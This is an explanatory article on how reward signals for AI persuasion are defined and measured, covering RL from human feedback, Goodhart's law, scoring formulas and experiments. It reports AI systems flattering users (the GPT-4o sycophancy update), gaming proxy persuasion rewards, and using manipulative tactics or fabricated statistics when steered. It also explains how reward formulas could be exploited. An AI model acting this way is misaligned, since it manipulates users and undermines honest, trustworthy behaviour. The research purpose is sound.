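# Defining and measuring reward signals for persuasion in AI systems

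## What is a reward signal for persuasion?

A reward signal is a number that a training process is designed to maximize. For a chess program, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A reward signal for persuasion scores how much an AI system has changed someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Developers can compute it from survey answers, from recorded actions such as clicks or donations, or from the replies of a second AI model that stands in for the person. None of these is quite the same as persuasion, and most of the subject's difficulties come from that difference.

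*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the researcher B. J. Fogg was writing in 1997 about computers as "persuasive technologies", designed to influence what users think and do. Designers of those systems mostly chose the persuasive techniques themselves, but a language model trained to maximize a score can find its own, including ones that its developers did not think of or would not have approved.

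### Rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that starts with no knowledge of heating. At each step the thermostat registers the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the heater at random. Over many rounds, actions that led to reward become more frequent, and it settles on a sensible rule, which researchers call a policy. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

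r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Anything that happens after the last reward counts for nothing. That hardly matters for a thermostat, but it matters a good deal for a persuader whose last reward arrives when the conversation ends.

The thermostat is an easy case because a thermometer measures what the designer cares about, whereas no instrument measures helpfulness or conviction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead learns the reward from people's judgements. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically choices between two answers, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a new answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and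 training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert traces the modern form of the method to 2017 work on Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that training maximises the average of r(x, y) − βD. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-n sampling.

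### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, place it inside the wider category of influence. Persuasion works through a person's own thinking, in a way the person could in principle resist, which sets it apart from coercion. Within persuasion they separate rational persuasion, which relies on open reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug is persuading rationally, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating. (Some philosophers keep the bare word "persuasion" for the doctor alone, but research on AI mostly uses it for both.)

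The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line, giving the example of a speaker who uses only true facts but selects them to support one side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats the separation of harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as unsettled.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, where someone bypasses a person's capacity to reason, from harm in the outcome, where the person ends up with a belief or choice against their own interest. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the Google DeepMind team measured the two separately by counting the manipulative cues in the model's messages and recording how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted. They called the second measure "persuasive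 efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative" because honest arguments can also shift someone's answers. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict persuasive efficacy.

A reward computed only from the outcome does not depend on how the system persuaded someone. A sound argument and an invented deadline receive the same reward if each moves a person's answer by five points. A developer who wants to favour the argument has to measure something about how the system argued and include that in the reward too.

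### Target, measurement and reward

Rewarding persuasion involves a target, a measurement and a reward. The target is the change somebody wants to bring about, such as a change in belief, intention or behavior. The measurement is what an observer can record, such as a survey answer or a click. The reward is the number a developer computes from such measurements and uses to train the AI system or select its outputs.

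*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the target of persuasion, its measurement and the reward can differ. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part in the experiments, and most of them talked with a language model instructed to persuade them on a political issue. The target was the participant's opinion. The researchers measured it by asking participants how much they agreed with a set of statements, on a percentage-point scale, before and after the conversation. To get a reward, they trained a version of OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change at each turn. The persuading system then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The reward was therefore a prediction about survey answers, which can be inaccurate even when participants report their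 opinions correctly, and participants can also misreport them.

Improving a measure of persuasion doesn't settle what it should target. Akbulut and colleagues had each participant state a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and after the conversation offered two further tasks, a commitment in principle and one involving money. A participant may move twenty points on the scale and still decline to spend anything. Whether that person counts as persuaded depends on whether the aim was to change a belief or prompt an action.

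### Goodhart's law

A quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, because it is easier to obtain, is a proxy. Proxies often serve well until somebody optimises them. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, which Lambert quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" in that sentence means the number under optimisation, which in training is the reward.)

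Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, provide an example from persuasion itself. They trained a small language model to win over a simulated persuadee, a second language model playing a person with a hidden reason to resist. The target was the persuadee's full acceptance of a proposal, in settings such as healthcare and financial advice. Acceptance comes at the end of a conversation if it comes at all, so the researchers also wanted a reward for each turn along the way. After every reply they put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated persuadee, out of the persuader's sight: had the persuader understood its worries, was the persuader persuasive, and did it feel more open to the proposal than before? For each question they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three gave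 a belief score B between −1 and +1, and the reward for turn t was half the change in that score:

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

Over a whole conversation the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves half the difference between the last score and the first.

With this turn-by-turn reward alone, the trained persuader won full acceptance in 19.2% of 120 test scenarios. The researchers then added a reward for how the conversation ended: +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection, adjusted by another model's rating of the persuader's strategy. Full acceptance rose to 52.5%. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a persuader can make a listener feel steadily better about a proposal without ever asking for a decision, and the turn-by-turn reward did little to encourage asking for one.

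In a run that kept the reward for the ending but doubled the weight on the belief score, the persuader raised this proxy to an average of +0.67, as high as the best version did. But it won full acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios, a little over half the best version's rate.

A developer who counted conditional acceptance as success would hardly have noticed this problem. In conditional acceptance, the persuadee agrees subject to one outside check, such as a written quote. The persuader trained on the belief score alone achieved this in 37.5% of scenarios. Adding full acceptances brings its total to 56.7%, about the same as the 56.6% for a version trained only on how conversations ended.

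Lambert describes a typical pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs rises for a time, peaks and then declines. Unlike a model that overfits by memorising its training examples, this model does get better at earning the reward, but the reward measures quality imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the pattern by using one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and training a second, imperfect one on its labels. They could then track the "true" score as they optimised against the imperfect model. The relationship between optimisation and the true score took a different mathematical form under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. The amount of optimisation also matters. Choosing among a dozen replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, typically shifts a model's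 behaviour much less than a long run of reinforcement learning against the same score.

### Persuasion as a goal and as a by-product

In the experiments of Hackenburg and Liu, persuasion was the declared goal, and the researchers built the reward around what they had chosen for the persuadee to believe or accept. Even then, the system may learn behaviors that nobody requested. Where Hackenburg and colleagues' training and prompting methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate, although the reward for belief change did not require false claims.

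Persuasion may also arise as a by-product when a developer rewards engagement (recorded use such as clicks, time spent or return visits) or users' approval, and influencing users is one way to earn that reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in late April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The update had introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, as one would expect if the fault lay in rewarding what users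 like. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The case is only suggestive evidence about approval rewards, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and did not isolate the effect of the buttons.

This may not have been persuasion, since no one at OpenAI intended to change users' minds. Jones and Bergen note that words such as "intend" apply awkwardly to language models, and one remedy they describe is to ask where the behaviour came from. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained examples, because developers rewarded persuasion directly, or because a prompt asked for it. Approval rewards can also lead a model to produce persuasive text indirectly.

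When persuasion is the declared goal, somebody has chosen a target belief, and a survey can measure movement towards it. When persuasion is a by-product of rewarding approval, the system has no target belief and may strengthen whatever the user already thought. A survey that measures movement towards a chosen position could miss that effect entirely.

### Barnes's argument

The first clear statement of the problem in terms of training signals is *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR. The essay draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman and estimates the cost of collecting feedback on persuasion. Jones and Bergen credit Daniel Kokotajlo with a related point in 2020 about how quickly such feedback could accumulate.

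The essay supposes a developer with $100 million who pays people $20 an hour to chat with an AI system and then report their opinions. That pays for 5 million hours, enough for 30 million examples if each chat takes ten minutes, and each example includes the person's own statement of what they now think. The budget covers only participants' time. At the same rate, the 56,283 conversations behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model would cost a little under $190,000.

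Barnes argued more broadly that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well, because an attempt takes minutes and feedback is immediate and plentiful. Training a system to explain things correctly is harder, because anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, but checking whether it was right may take an expert. Barnes saw this difference as a special case of the alignment problem, the general difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. Because of this difference, Barnes argued, training on "naive customer feedback signals" will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their existing misconceptions, even if no developer sets out to persuade. The essay appeared more than three years before the GPT-4o update.

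In the same essay, Barnes called asking people what they think straight after a conversation "not an ideal reward signal", because it is short-term and because what people say they believe may not be what they believe. Barnes separated beliefs that strongly inform a person's actions from professed beliefs that serve more to show membership in a group. The latter are probably easier to change, and they matter less. Data on lasting changes that show up in behaviour is harder to gather, though Barnes thought follow-up surveys and long-term records of product use could supply some of it, and expected the task to get easier once people talked with AI systems regularly.

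Barnes also pointed out that a persuader may not need to produce a lasting belief in one conversation. It may be enough if the person comes to trust the system above other sources of advice and returns to it before the effect of the last conversation wears off. If so, a developer who wanted to change minds permanently would have a reason to reward return visits too.

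## What should count as successful persuasion?

Barnes questioned when to ask people what they believe and how far to trust their answers, but a developer also has to turn those answers into a score. Suppose someone rates a statement at 45 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), talks with an AI system that argues for the statement, and then rates it at 49. Depending on the formula, that conversation scores 49, 4, 0.07 or 0. The formulas can also rank two messages differently, so systems trained on different formulas will learn different things.

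### Scores for a single conversation

The simplest score is the person's agreement at the end:

after

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) classifies nine published persuasion tests, four of which score an outcome without comparing it to a baseline. One of the four, MakeMePay, counts payments, and omitting the baseline does little harm if nobody would have paid without being asked. It does more harm when a test measures opinions, because many people agree with a statement before anyone argues for it. A system rewarded for agreement alone would learn to target those people if it could choose its audience.

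Most studies of opinion therefore subtract the starting point:

s × (after − before)

Here s is +1 if the persuader argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, applied this formula to conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the statement if the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise, so everyone could move at least 50 points in the direction it argued. Someone whose first answer happened to be more extreme than their usual view will tend to give a milder one the second time, and under this rule the formula counts that as persuasion. A system free to choose its audience would choose people who start far from its position and hold their views weakly.

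A move from 85 to 95 and a move from 20 to 30 both score 10 on this measure, although the first covers two thirds of the distance that was left. Dividing by the room left to move takes account of that (for a persuader arguing in favour):

(after − before) / (100 − before)

The first move now scores 0.67 and the second 0.125. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a persuader on a version of this score, reasoning that agreement is harder to raise when it is already high. But a move from 98 to 99, which may be accidental, scores as much as a move from 0 to 50. Rewarding a system this way would encourage it to concentrate on people who already nearly agree.

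A designer may instead care only about which side people end up on. The score is then 1 if the person starts below 50 and finishes above it, and 0 otherwise. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a similar rule, counting a success when the target's most probable stance switches from, say, "disagree" to "agree". It also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the target's whole distribution of belief changed. That divergence is never negative, so on its own it would also reward an argument that hardened the target's opposition. The midpoint rule rewards change in only one direction, but it gives nothing for moving someone from 5 to 45. A system trained on it would learn to find people in the high forties, push them just past 50 and stop.

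A looser definition counts any movement in the intended direction as success. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) used this measure alongside the average size of the shift on a seven-point scale. In its study of 33 people, a model that debated participants using both personal details and fabricated statistics had a 51% chance of moving someone in the intended direction, compared with 32% for reading an argument written by a person. Because a one-point shift counts as much as a six-point shift under this definition, the easiest way to score well is to get a small concession from everybody.

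### A worked example

Suppose a hundred people all start at 45, and Message A moves every one of them to 49. Message B, shown to another hundred people who also start at 45, moves ten of them to 65 and leaves the other ninety at 45. A third hundred see no message, but all rise to 48 over the same period, perhaps because of something in the news.

| Measure | Message A | Message B | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
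| Average final agreement | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Average before-and-after change | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Average share of the room covered | 7.3% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| People who moved up at all | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| People who crossed the midpoint | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average final agreement minus that of the untreated group | +1 | −1 | – |

A produces the larger average change (4 versus 2), while B produces more midpoint crossings (10 versus 0). I don't think either ranking is a mistake. A campaign facing a referendum tomorrow would want B, while one that expects to reach the same people again next month might prefer A.

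The drift is a separate problem, because each message's before-and-after score includes 3 points that the message did not cause. A scores 4 points, but people who saw no message moved 3, so A added only 1. B did worse on average than no message. It moved ten people a long way, but the other ninety stayed at 45 when they would otherwise have risen to 48. Counting the people who moved in the "right" direction doesn't solve this, since everyone in the untreated group moved that way.

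A lopsided pattern like B's also appears in real data. Moore and colleagues grouped participants by how their beliefs changed during a conversation. One cluster of 44 people shifted by about 4 points on average, and another of 40 people shifted by about 44. The average across both clusters is about 23 points, but few participants shifted by close to that amount.

### The treatment effect

What the before-and-after score lacks is the belief the person would have reported at the end without the message. Economists write this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be what a person would report after receiving the message, and Y(0) what the same person would report at the same moment without it. The effect of the message on that person is

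Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is the belief a person would hold after receiving a message, and Y(0) is the belief they would hold at the same moment without it. Jun and Lee (2018) stress in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that nobody observes both, since a person either received the message or did not. The belief recorded beforehand is not Y(0), because it was measured at an earlier moment.

Groups offer a way round this. If researchers decide at random who gets the message, the two groups would have ended up about the same on average had neither received it. The untreated group's average can then stand in for the treated group's missing Y(0), which gives the treatment effect:

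average(after, with message) − average(after, without message)

This is the soundest definition of persuasive success because it counts only what the message changed. It doesn't require a measurement before the message, although researchers usually take one because adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) used this definition to compare AI systems with human persuaders. The control group also chatted with an AI system, but about a neutral topic, so the subtraction removed any effect of the chat itself as well as of passing time. In the first experiment, AI shifted agreement by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters shifted it by about 8. The study also reports how many people crossed the midpoint. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI,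 compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The 48% includes anyone who would have changed sides after a chat about something else, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative.

A treatment effect also depends on who is in the sample. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement, perhaps partly because the second group had little room to agree more.

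### The persuasion rate

For actions that people either take or don't, such as voting, economists often report a persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use it wherever they can in a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

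f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares that receive the message, and y₀ is the share that would act without any message. In the model behind the formula, the people who act are those who would have done so anyway, plus a fixed fraction f of those who receive the message and would not otherwise have acted. Leaving percentages aside, the share that acts is therefore y = y₀ + e·f·(1 − y₀). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the persuasion rate.

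DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the persuasion rate with a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, then only 2% of the group could have been persuaded, and the persuasion rate is 50%. Published rates are mostly lower. In an early experiment, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. Canvassers contacted only 27% of households, so the persuasion rate was about 16%.

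The persuasion rate can rank audiences differently from a raw effect. In one experiment in the survey, a clothing retailer sent some customers five extra catalogues over eight months. The number of purchases rose by 14% among occasional customers and 5% among frequent ones, but the persuasion rate, calculated from the share who bought anything, was higher for the frequent customers (7.0% against 4.3%). A retailer deciding which group to send catalogues to would therefore choose differently depending on which measure it used.

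The persuasion rate also claims to know more about individuals than an experiment can show. Jun and Lee define it properly as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it:

P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

The persuasion rate is the share of people who act on a message among those who would not have acted without it. This excludes "preaching to the converted", but it depends on what the same person would do with and without the message, and only one of these can be observed. If the message never puts anybody off, the rate is the treatment effect divided by the share who would not have acted without it. Without that assumption, the data often give only a range, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains. For example, suppose 40% of people would donate without a message and 60% with it. The message could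 have won over a third of the non-donors and lost nobody, or it could have won over every non-donor and driven away every existing donor.

The standard formula can exceed 100%, because it assumes that people who receive the message resemble everyone else. If the mailing above had raised turnout by 3 points, the formula would give 150%. A 3-point rise could happen if the 10% who received the mailing included unusually many habitual non-voters. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes, in the abstract of its published version, that the standard formula often overstates the true rate.

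When an AI system talks to everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group, the exposure terms drop out. If crossing the midpoint counts as the action, the persuasion rate in the worked example is 10% for message B and 0% for message A. A developer who selects systems by this rate would need to watch for audiences in which few people remain to be convinced, because small errors in the measured shares then become large errors in the rate.

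### What to use for one conversation

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each conversation or reply, but the treatment effect cannot be observed at that level, so developers need a substitute for Y(0), what the person would have believed without the message. The person's earlier belief works if nothing else would have changed it. The average belief of similar people who received no message is accurate for the group but may be wrong for an individual. A reward model can predict the outcome, but it will reproduce whatever measure its developers trained it on. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model to predict belief change, although they reported most of their results as differences from a control group.

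This substitution does less damage than one might expect when a system is only choosing between replies to the same person. The starting belief and the outside drift are the same whichever reply it sends, so subtracting them, or forgetting to, cannot change which reply scores best on average. In the worked example A beats B by 2 points on final agreement, on before-and-after change and on the treatment effect. (Midpoint crossings are another matter, because they reward a different pattern of movement.)

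Scoring persuasion by before-and-after change in opinion becomes a problem when the system, or whoever runs it, can influence which conversations take place. A system that can pick its topics would learn to favour those on which opinion was already moving in the direction it argues for. A developer who tested two systems in different months could easily mistake the effect of a change in the news for a difference in skill.

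### Belief, intention or behaviour

All of these formulas can be applied to a belief, a stated intention or an action. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, counts all three as direct outcomes and separates them from proxies such as how good people thought a message was, which can suggest persuasion without showing that anybody changed. Studies mix these measures freely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) took 12 estimates from the seven experiments that met its criteria, all of which compared models with human persuaders. Ten of the estimates were classed as attitudes, one as an intention and one as behaviour, but two of the ten were ratings of how effective the message seemed. Converting results like these to standard deviations doesn't make them measurements of the same thing.

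Measuring attitudes or behaviour can lead to different conclusions about which methods persuade best. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight causes and sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and submitted a name and email address. In the second experiment, talking with the AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

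With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, so the result for one strategy is more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The effect was 21.2 points for helping people plan how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. A system rewarded for belief change would probably learn to supply information, while one rewarded for signatures would learn to ask for commitments and plans. The two systems would also learn to seek out different people, because the effects on attitudes were concentrated among those who did not yet support the cause, and the effects on signing among those who already did.

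The same persuader can still be good at both. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers at changing attitudes and at raising money for Save the Children, although they gave the AI a strategy chosen for the fundraising.

Intentions fall somewhere in between. They are easy to collect, but a system rewarded for them would learn to get people to make promises, whether or not they kept them.

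### How long a change must last

Barnes objected that answers collected right after a conversation measure short-term effects, but timing also matters within a conversation. In the more persuadable of Moore and colleagues' two clusters, beliefs shifted sharply early on and then partly reverted, so a system rewarded for the largest shift at any point would learn to produce temporary shifts.

Most of the effect fades over longer periods. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from the contest with human persuaders five to ten months later, AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The immediate score therefore ranked the two kinds of persuader correctly, which is encouraging for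 anyone who wants to train on it, but it overstated AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

Persuasion can succeed without lasting change. The fundraising experiment found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but the charity still had the money from the first one. For a single vote or purchase, the change only has to last until the person acts. A health habit has to continue, so a reward based on same-day change would be close to useless.

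A designer who wants persuasion to last can give the reward later, or give part of it at each follow-up. The system would then be rewarded for anything that keeps a belief in place, including good reasons, but also repeated reminders and discouraging people from hearing the other side. Asking people months later whether they are glad they changed their minds does not fully solve this problem, because the system may have changed the preferences they use to judge.

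### Whether strengthening a view counts

Someone whose agreement with a claim rises from 60 to 90 on a 0–100 scale has not changed sides. This counts as a 30-point shift if success is measured by before-and-after change, but as no success if it requires crossing the midpoint. Akbulut and colleagues report strengthened and flipped beliefs as separate outcomes.

There are decent arguments for counting reinforcement of existing views. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount that early research on election campaigns found that months of political messages left most people more convinced of what they already thought, and very few switched parties. Joseph Klapper concluded in 1960 that mass persuasion was more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them. If reinforcement is most of persuasion's effect, a score that ignores it will miss most of the influence. The petition experiments also support counting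 it, since a measure restricted to converts would have left out the supporters on whom the AI had the most effect.

On the other hand, reward for strengthening existing views may be easy to earn. If the system argues for a fixed position and can choose its audience, it will learn to rally sympathisers wherever that takes less effort than winning over opponents. If it can also choose the position, the easiest policy is to find out what each person thinks and agree with them more forcefully. A designer who wants conversions but also wants to give rallying some credit could score the two separately and explicitly choose a weight for each.

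### True and false conclusions

None of the formulas has a term for whether the claim is true. They would give the same reward for persuading someone that vaccines cause autism as for persuading them that vaccines don't, if the person's belief moved by the same number of points.

A system trained this way need not learn to lie, because persuasion seems to depend more on the number of claims it makes. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to use fabricated information, which made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. When the researchers used their reward model to select replies from open-weight models, the models made about one more checkable claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. In the later contest with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally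 associated with persuasion, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were wrong. Rewarding belief change alone would therefore encourage a system to make more claims and give it little incentive to check them.

Where a statement has a known answer, a designer can reward movement towards that answer. Let t be 100 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The reward is then the reduction in the person's error:

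|before − t| − |after − t|

A system rewarded this way would lose by arguing successfully for a falsehood. It could still use a bad argument for a true conclusion.

This approach needs someone to supply t. Jones and Bergen note that falsity is hard to determine because people dispute many claims and the accepted answer to some has changed. Questions about what a government ought to do may have no t. The designer can still check the factual claims in the argument, but has to decide separately whether to reward persuading people of the conclusion.

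## How reliably can persuasion be measured in people?

Suppose someone's agreement with a statement rises from 45 to 49 after a conversation with an AI system. They may have changed their mind a little, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, given an answer they don't believe, or placed the slider slightly differently the second time. Even a real change may fade within weeks or have no effect on what the person does.

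Some of these errors are random and average out over enough people. Others push scores in one direction and remain in the average, and a system trained on the scores can learn to make these errors larger.

### Pleasing the researcher

Participants who work out what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group doesn't necessarily remove it. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about neutral topics such as recycling. Those chats gave no hint of which view on asylum policy the researchers might expect, but people who have just heard several minutes of argument for one side can guess which view is expected.

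The evidence on demand effects is reassuring but indirect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, found that 73% of respondents thought the study was partly about creators' effects on political attitudes. The treatment still did not increase their reports of voting or attending protests, which it might have done if they were trying to look good. Neither test involved an AI persuader trained on people's answers. Such a system might learn to coax people into agreeing during the chat, since someone who has just conceded a point may find it awkward to return to their original rating.

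Hackenburg and colleagues offer another argument from their contest between AI and human persuaders. AI's effect was still detectable five to ten months later, which is hard to explain if participants were only trying to please the researchers. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 points could have been either sincere opinions that faded or polite answers that participants didn't feel bound by later. Researchers can't tell which from a follow-up survey.

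### Views that people profess but do not hold

People also misreport for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. *How social media creators shape mass politics* checked participants against turnout records and found that 28% had said they voted when they had not. The treatment effects on political positions were nearly identical for people who misreported and people who told the truth.

Untrue answers do not always bias a comparison between groups. If equal shares of both groups overstate their support for a policy by equal amounts, the overstatement cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. The comparison is biased when the message itself changes how much people misreport. A persuader that makes one answer seem like the respectable one could increase stated agreement without changing what anybody thinks, and the measured treatment effect would include that increase.

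### Asking people to act

One way to check a professed view is to ask people to give up money or effort for it. In their first petition experiment, with 8,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. The evidence was weakest for the most laborious task, in which participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise three pence a click. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a single petition, on child poverty.

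In these experiments, effects on support and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated. Participants' reports of how much they learned suggest a reason. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. Chance may also explain part of the result. In the second experiment, the eight strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than in their effects on support, and chance affects a ranking more when the items are close together.

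Donations show a clearer difference between persuaders. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about 7 pence more after talking with one of 18 professional canvassers. This was real money, but the amounts were small enough that somebody might give them up to look generous to a researcher. Behavioural measures therefore reduce the problem of insincere answers but don't eliminate it.

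### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in the same people. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.
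- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal but also instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants read six short arguments on cards, which also favoured one side, and did not talk with the model.

Before and after the conversation or the cards, participants rated a policy or a choice between two health supplements from 0 to 100, or divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds. If they started on the side opposite the persuader's goal, their belief counted as "flipped" when it crossed the midpoint. Otherwise, it counted as "strengthened" when it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, so a rise to 79 counted as no change.

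Participants then received two offers. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a civic group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask for a consultation and trade part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, though participants did not know this when they decided.

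The study reports each result as an odds ratio comparing the model with the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not (49% did), compared with 99 and 489 among those who saw the cards (17%). The odds ratio is (316/328) / (99/489), or 4.76. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

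| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Signed the petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
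| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Staked the bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asked for a consultation | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
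| Health | Paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

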